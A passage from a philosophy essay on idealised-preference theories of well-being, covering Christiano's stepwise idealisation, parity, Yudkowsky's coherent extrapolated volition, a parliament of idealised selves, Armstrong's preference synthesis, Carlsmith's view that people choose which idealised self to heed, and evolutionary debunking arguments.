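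Paul Christiano defends a more cautious way of idealising. A person would improve herself in small steps rather than jump to a galaxy-sized mind, and each version of her would have to approve the next. She might begin by resting and removing obvious dangers, then let that slightly better version decide how to continue. This should prevent the worst failures, since no early version would agree to a blow on the head. It is also less circular than the self-approval test, because the version who judges each step has not yet taken it.

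But a series of acceptable steps can lead to a view the original person would have rejected. Suppose Ines will trust any advisor whose figure is within five points of her own. Eight steps can take her from 50% to 90%, or from 50% to 10%. Each version of her approves the next in either direction, so the method doesn't remove path dependence. Christiano doesn't claim it does. He thinks the heuristic loses its value after the first few steps have dealt with the most urgent problems, and that even simple improvements can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

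It is also an empirical question whether people would stay recognisably themselves through many such steps, and ordinary life provides only weak evidence about it. Many adults are glad they no longer have the values they held at 15, but they are judging the change by the values it gave them. It would be more informative to ask 15-year-olds whether they would accept each stage of the change and the adult they would be at the end.

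## Ways to revise or replace idealised-preference accounts

### Counting only what the selves agree on

Maria's idealised selves disagree about the job abroad, but they may agree about a great deal else, and a theorist could restrict the account to what they agree on. On this revision,

X is better for a person than Y if and only if every acceptable idealised version of her would want her to have X rather than Y.

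Suppose Maria has four options for next year. She could take a job abroad, stay near her parents, split the year between the two places, or stay and put all her savings into a friend's casino scheme. Three idealised versions of Maria rank these options for her.

| Idealised self | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Maria at 25 | Go, split, stay, casino |
| Maria at 40 | Split, go, stay, casino |
| Maria at 60 | Split, stay, go, casino |

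There are six pairs of options, and the selves agree on how to rank four of them. All three prefer splitting the year to staying, and all three put the casino scheme last. They disagree about whether going is better than splitting the year and whether it is better than staying. Maria should therefore reject the casino scheme, and also staying, because splitting the year is better. That leaves going and splitting the year.

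A ranking built this way has no cycles if each self's own ranking has none. If all the selves prefer X to Y and Y to Z, they all prefer X to Z. So disagreement between the selves leaves gaps in what is good for Maria but no contradictions.

The gaps can still cause trouble over time, as they did with Parfit's growing populations. Maria could give up splitting the year for the job abroad, and a month later give up the job to stay. Neither choice is worse than the one it replaces, yet all three selves rank staying below splitting the year. She can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option she has already given up, but then what she may choose today depends on what she gave up last month.

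The harder problem is deciding which selves are acceptable. If we add a fourth self who loves gambling above everything and otherwise agrees with Maria at 25, three of the four rankings disappear because the selves no longer all agree on them. A theorist might therefore require the agreement of only nine selves in ten, but this can bring cycles back. With ten selves and ten options, the first self might rank the options from 1 to 10, the second from 2 to 10 and then 1, the third from 3 to 10 and then 1 and 2, and so on. Nine selves would then prefer option 1 to option 2, nine would prefer 2 to 3, and so on, until nine prefer option 10 to option 1.

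A defender can reply that nobody needs an exact boundary, since Carlsmith's brick-eating would be a mistake wherever we reasonably draw it. That seems right for projects that hardly any version of a person would favour, but it doesn't help much with Nora's case. If a fully informed Nora who still craves the drug counts as an acceptable version, the account may leave the drug and sobriety unranked. If the theorist excludes her, he needs a reason to distrust the craving, and the earlier accounts did not easily provide one.

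### Incomparable, or on a par

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, follow the philosopher Ruth Chang in distinguishing incomparable options from incommensurable values. Two values are *incommensurable* if no common scale measures both. Two options are comparable or incomparable only in some respect, which Chang calls a *covering value*. If going abroad and splitting the year are incomparable for Maria, they are incomparable in a particular respect, such as how good they are for her career.

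Walasek and Brown give the example of a university choosing between two candidates for a post. The first has an h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work, of 62, and students rate her teaching 4 out of 10. The second has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. The first is clearly the better researcher and the second the better teacher, but Walasek and Brown think there is no further scale of academic quality on which a 22-point lead in h-index could outweigh a 3-point lead in teaching. If the selectors consider only these two people, they must decide on research alone or teaching alone.

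This seems too strong. If the second candidate's teaching rating were 4.1, nearly every committee that cared about both would appoint the first. People can apparently make some trade-offs without having a scale that covers all of them.

In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, but they don't seem exactly equal either, because then a very slightly more creative Mozart would be more creative than Michelangelo, and it isn't clear that he would be. Chang then imagines a sculptor so bad that Mozart is plainly more creative, who improves in tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. She thinks no single tiny step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so she concludes that Mozart and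 Michelangelo are comparable, and calls them *on a par*. A critic could answer that tiny steps also turn a heap of sand into a few grains, and that "more creative than" may just be vague somewhere along the way.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's definition of parity fits idealised selves well. Two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. If we count a preference as permissible when some acceptable idealised self has it, going abroad and splitting the year are on a par for Maria. They aren't equally good, since a slightly higher salary abroad would probably not change any self's mind. Their parity doesn't settle which she should pick, but it means that she isn't overlooking a right answer and that neither option is worse than the other.

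### When CEV should hold back

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) also relies on agreement, both within and between people. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed it as the first instruction for an extremely powerful artificial intelligence. The machine would work out what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would act only where its predictions converge and our wishes agree. It would also extrapolate and interpret our wishes in the way we wish it to.

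The clause about the people we wished we were matters a lot because it can exclude desires that conflict with a person's own values. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky therefore wouldn't count the murder as part of what Fred really wants.

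He expected many wishes to be less clear than this, and proposed three measures of how unclear they are.

| Measure | What makes it high | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Nobody can predict what the person would want | There is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow |
| Muddle | The person's wishes contradict themselves | You won't want the banana if you get it, but will complain if you don't |
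| Distance | The person today would find the wish hard to accept or understand | A remote future self prizes cheesecake for reasons you can't grasp |

The conflicts between idealised selves fit these headings fairly well. Ines's views on charity have a large spread if nobody has fixed the order in which she reads the two books. Bykvist's character, who would prefer to be single if married and married if single, is muddled, like the banana eater. Galaxy Joe's wishes are very distant from Carlsmith's.

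All three measures are reasons for the machine to hold back, and they weaken a case for acting more than a case for preventing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could block a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If spread and muddle are too great, the machine mustn't guess, and should instead leave the question open, ask a programmer, or shut down safely.

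Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives an example of the intended result. Nearly everyone would still want not to be killed by a paperclip-making machine, however much they learned, but they might never agree on pizza toppings. An AI that follows the proposal should therefore prevent the killing but take no action on toppings.

But holding back also has consequences. In Armstrong's case of the imperfect brain copies, people's informed wishes might conflict badly. If the machine therefore did nothing, people who might have survived as copies would die. People might also disagree about whether doing nothing was cautious, since some might think of copying as the intervention and others of death as the harm to prevent.

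Yudkowsky himself called the three measures ad hoc. Within two days of writing the essay, he decided that the rules about how much agreement the machine needs might not belong in its first instruction, because they could make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. He answers many objections by saying that CEV only has to be good enough to ask people what they want, which might not be CEV. A poor first version would then matter less, but it would still matter, because he also allowed that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final versions.

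If the method found no agreement at all among people's wishes, Arbital recommends suspecting the method, on the grounds that there must be some way to help people. Someone's preferences among three pizza toppings might form a cycle, like the traveller's. A friend could help him by offering all three at once and seeing which he picks, or by giving him the one he would enjoy most. She could also let him choose and only make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. Or she could explain the cycle and ask what he would like her to do about it, using one of the other methods if his answer depended on how she explained it.

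Any of these methods would be kind, and with pizza it hardly matters if they lead to different toppings. But they could also lead to different treatment for the woman who controlled the electrode in her own brain, so choosing between them would be most of the problem in her case. She would perhaps have picked the current, and she enjoyed it, but when calm she sometimes asked her family to limit it.

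### Finding out or defining

Arbital's approach is easier to defend if CEV is a way of finding out what people value. crazy88's article treats it this way, and so allows for some error in CEV. Similarly, a thermometer that is half a degree out can still be useful to a doctor, and its error doesn't change the patient's temperature.

But the comparison with a thermometer assumes that value exists independently of the idealised attitudes used to measure it. A hedonist could accept this and use coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a measure, treating people's informed wishes as good but imperfect evidence of what would please them. For someone who thinks that idealised attitudes make things valuable, there may be no right answer to approximate when two careful extrapolations disagree.

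CEV's supporters have tended to hold that second kind of view. Yudkowsky wrote that he could only take the answer he would give if he knew more and had grown wiser, and call it right. Arbital pairs CEV with a theory on which asking what is right means asking what an idealised version of oneself would want. Critics of CEV's accuracy can therefore fairly treat it as a method, but separating the method from the theory of value that usually comes with it doesn't protect that theory from criticism.

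### A parliament of selves

crazy88's article suggests putting a person's idealised selves into a parliament, an idea it adapts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. We would simulate many versions of Maria, starting from different ages and developing in different ways, and appoint some of them as members. They would then vote on her choices and trade votes with one another.

This avoids several of Sobel's objections. The selves have a way to reach a decision when they disagree, and none of them has to live one life after another with her memory wiped in between. Trading also avoids part of the problem of finding a common scale. Suppose the selves have to decide whether Maria takes the job and whether she spends every August with her parents. The younger self cares mostly about the job and the older self mostly about August, so each gives way on the other question, and to do this she only has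 to compare her own preferences.

What the members agree to, however, depends on what would happen if they failed to agree. In Bostrom's original version, a randomly chosen member would then decide everything. A note that Yudkowsky added to Arbital's account in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious flaw in this rule. Suppose 1% of members sincerely want to make everyone else's world hellish, and that such a world would be 100 times as bad as a good world is good. For everybody else, the expected value of failing to agree is

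0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

That is slightly worse than getting nothing. The other 99% would therefore hand over all the world's resources in exchange for a promise of no harm. Yudkowsky accepted this as reason enough to reject the rule. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, perhaps including himself, was not ready to carry out CEV.

The same thing could happen inside one person's parliament if a few of her possible selves despised her. We could change the rule so that Maria's life goes on as it is if the members fail to agree. That would remove the threat, but it would also give an advantage to members who like her present life.

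Voting without trading has a different problem, because majority preferences can form a cycle. Of Bykvist's three possible selves, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, even though each self's preferences are consistent. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no voting rule can turn every possible set of rankings into one coherent ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The rule must follow any unanimous preference, compare two options using only the voters' rankings of those two, and not let one voter always decide. Walasek and Brown apply the theorem to a single person's values. They argue that if those values share no common scale and each supplies only a ranking, some inconsistency in the person's choices is unavoidable.

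A theorist could escape Arrow's conclusion by letting the members report how strongly they prefer things, but then he needs the common scale again. He also has to decide whom to appoint. crazy88 warns that if most of a person's possible lives would drive her mad, a parliament chosen at random could be mostly insane. He or she also concedes that no member will have lived every life she votes on, and that the members might still think an ordinary person better off dead.

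Its authors say they would feel better informed about their own values if they knew how such a parliament had voted. That is reasonable, and it supports treating the vote as evidence, but not letting it define what is good for Maria, because the result depends on appointments and rules that somebody had to choose.

### Assembling values from partial preferences

Armstrong's proposal starts with what he calls *partial preferences* rather than with whole selves. A partial preference compares two situations that differ in only one respect. Someone may prefer being rich to being poor, or a well-lit street to an alley where she might get mugged. We would discover these preferences by asking short hypothetical questions, and avoid long or manipulative questioning because it can create new preferences.

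The next step is to group similar preferences and extend each to situations the person hasn't considered. We would then weight each one by its strength and add them up. If pᵢ(x) measures how well an outcome x satisfies preference i, and wᵢ is that preference's weight, the value of the outcome is

w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + w₃p₃(x) + …

Preferences about preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern. Suppose Maya's desire to spend an evening watching videos has a weight of 6 and her desire to see friends has a weight of 4.5, but she wishes she cared less about videos. If that wish lowers the weight for videos by 2, to 4, she should see her friends, but if it lowers it by only 1, to 5, she should watch videos.

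Armstrong's approach has an advantage over older ones because he proposes to synthesise a person's values and doesn't claim to uncover a consistent set that she had all along. So his approach avoids the objection of Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden that there is no consistent agent hidden beneath people's errors. He wants an adequate result and doesn't claim it is the best possible.

The weights still need a justification. Weighting preferences by strength of feeling would give far too much weight to cravings. Armstrong prefers to use the rate at which a person trades one preference against another, but that rate can change. The buprenorphine patients valued the same future dose differently before and after that day's medication. He also gives less weight to judgements about extreme situations, because people's concepts lose their usual associations there. This is prudent, though it leaves the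 synthesis with less evidence in the cases where people's ordinary values no longer guide them.

Adding is only one way to combine preferences. Suppose one life scores 9 for pleasure and 1 for honesty, and another scores 4 for each. The first has the higher total, 10 against 8, but the second is better if we judge each life by its lowest score. For preferences about what kind of person to be, Armstrong suggests a rule close to the lowest-score one, so that a large gain in one respect can't easily make up for the near-total loss of another. He hopes the choice of method won't matter much, because strong general preferences, such as the wish that nobody kill everyone, should rule out disastrous results under any sensible method. That may well be true of disasters, but it gives no reason to expect the methods to agree about Maya's evening.

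Wei Dai worried mainly about preferences about preferences. He thought many people have terrible ones, or at least very different ones, and so would end up with different values. If there are moral truths that don't depend on us, these people can't all be right, and a powerful machine that acted on the synthesis could make their mistakes permanent. He would have been less worried if the synthesis started from a careful moral philosopher.

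Armstrong replied that in such cases he would give more weight to the person's ordinary preferences than to her ideas about which preferences to have. This would help the man whose family taught him to be ashamed of desiring men, but it would harm Nora, whose wish to be rid of her craving is more trustworthy than the craving itself. We can easily tell these cases apart by judging that the man's shame is misplaced and Nora's wish is not, but the method was supposed to produce those judgements.

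Dai also pointed out that he values the existence of happy conscious experiences but can't extend this value to every possible physical system, because he doesn't know which ones are conscious. Armstrong agreed that present machine-learning techniques couldn't do this. He placed the problem at an earlier stage of his project, where we work out what the terms in a person's preferences refer to. But if the person's idea of consciousness doesn't settle whether some systems are conscious, that stage will also require a decision about them.

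### Choosing which self to heed

Carlsmith concludes that people can't avoid such decisions, and that each person has to make some of them for herself. Suppose Ines believes she should do whatever she would do if she were fully informed. Once she is fully informed, this means she should do whatever she decides to do, which doesn't help her decide. If every version of her tries to match some better version, none of them can settle what to do.

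Carlsmith therefore treats idealised selves as possible advisors, and thinks it is up to the person which of them to trust and how far. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that self. What the friend would value under certain conditions is one more fact about the world, and he still has to choose how to respond to it. On this view, people partly create their values through such choices, and they do so before all the facts are in as well as after.

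This answer is attractive when the person's attitudes really don't settle the question. The woman whose husband marries her duplicate, or the person deciding whether an imperfect copy would be survival enough, may have nothing left to discover. The answer also suits Maria, who can make the year abroad her project and stop asking which option was better. Carlsmith borrows the contrast between active and passive views of ethics from Chang, who has similarly argued that when two options are on a par, we can give ourselves a reason to pursue one by committing to it.

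Whether such a choice can be mistaken is less clear. Carlsmith says it is in a sense infallible, because it doesn't aim to match anything. One commenter on his essay thought "infallible" was the wrong word, since we wouldn't call someone's taste in food infallible. Carlsmith doesn't want the choice to be arbitrary, and notes that it differs from picking between two identical tins of soup, where we don't care which we get. He admits he has no worked-out account of what makes it non-arbitrary.

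People can still make ordinary mistakes. Ines might trust an advisor because she misunderstands his recommendations, or commit to giving away 90% of her spare money when she will need it for rent. She might also choose something that clashes with commitments she isn't willing to give up. The worrying case is a choice with none of these mistakes. If Nora at 31 knows everything and decides to side with her craving, she seems to have made the drug good for her by deciding that it is. The same would be true of someone who decided to trust the contented users of the bliss machine.

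A defender could let choice settle only what the first revision leaves open. A person could then choose between options on which her acceptable selves disagree, but she couldn't make the casino scheme good for her by favouring it. This limit is sensible, but the defender would again have to say which selves are acceptable. A person's choices can also change over time. Nora might commit herself to sobriety on Monday and to the drug on Friday. A theorist could count only commitments that last, but that might not rule out the drug, since an addiction can last for decades.

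### Value that doesn't wait for preferences

Hedonists, objective-list theorists and other realists about value can avoid these problems because they deny that incoherent preferences make a person's good incoherent. If the traveller's preferences form a cycle, a hedonist can treat the cycle as a fact about her psychology and still say that New York is best for her if she would enjoy it most.

Hedonism and objective-list theories explain much of what seems wrong with addiction. The rats that kept returning to the electrified rod wanted something that gave them pain and no visible pleasure. A hedonist can conclude that this was bad for them without asking what an idealised rat would want. She can say the same of a drug user whose wanting has grown as her enjoyment has faded. If someone still enjoys drinking, the hedonist weighs the enjoyment against the suffering that the drinking causes. An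 objective-list theorist can add that Nora is losing her friends and her freedom. He can make the same point about Frankfurt's willing addict, whom most idealised-preference theorists find hard to criticise.

Hedonism and objective-list theories can lead to different advice about the bliss machine. If the bliss is real and lasts, a hedonist should recommend the machine even to people it horrifies. If friendship and understanding are on the objective list, staying out may be better even for people who would love it inside. On either view, increasing a user's enthusiasm without increasing her pleasure wouldn't change the advice, though it could on Bykvist's rule.

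The usual objection to hedonism and objective-list theories is that they may imply that a person's life is going well because it contains things she doesn't care about. A hedonist can answer that hardly anyone is indifferent to her own pleasure. An objective-list theorist can require that a person endorse the items on the list before they benefit her, but then conflicts among her endorsements matter again. Objective lists can also leave gaps in the ranking of lives. If friendship and knowledge are both good and no common scale measures them, some lives may be on a par however clearly everyone thinks.

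Moral predicaments raise a different difficulty for realists. A realist can say that the man who promised to keep his dying friend's secret may be obliged to reveal it, even if he would feel torn forever. But the man still has to find out whether he is obliged, and his evidence consists largely of the same conflicting convictions and of judgements about other cases, which may depend on which case he considered first. Similarly, a realist who accepts the impossibility theorems knows that one of several attractive principles must be false, but not which one. An idealised-preference theorist may have to accept such cases as gaps in value, whereas for a realist they are questions whose answers she doesn't know and may have no way to learn.

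### Whether evolution undermines the evidence

*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates a further reason to doubt that our convictions are good evidence of independent truths about value, using an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobabs are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have grounds for holding it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true.

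According to *evolutionary debunking arguments*, natural selection shaped our values to a significant extent by favouring whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that there is no reason to think knowing independent truths about value would have helped them do that, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our values matched those truths.

The argument may prove too much if it is applied to everything we value. Dale and Saad note that when an argument would overturn so many of our beliefs, we may be more justified in rejecting the argument than the beliefs. They also note that some critics think this argument would undermine beliefs unrelated to value. Narrower versions are more plausible. For instance, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution discredits the conviction that we should put our own interests first, but not the principle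 of caring impartially about everyone, which natural selection is unlikely to have favoured.

A realist could use such a narrow argument to settle conflicts that seemed to have no principled resolution. If the argument works, Ines should trust the book about strangers over the book about special ties, however persuasive she finds the second. But many people are much surer that they should favour their own children than of any theory about how selection shaped their beliefs. A hedonist can also say that we know pleasure is good from how it feels, not from an inherited opinion. A debunker will answer that animals that found food and sex good were bound to leave more descendants, so we would be confident that pleasure is good whether or not it is.

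Street herself responded by giving up the idea that truths about value are independent of our attitudes. She defends a form of constructivism in which the moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's actual moral attitudes. If evolution had given us other attitudes, the moral facts would have been different too, so it is no coincidence that our values roughly match them. Dale and Saad suggest that a realist who finds the debunking arguments convincing might fall back on a view of this kind. She would then need a procedure that turns conflicting attitudes into verdicts, such as which of the two books Ines should read first.
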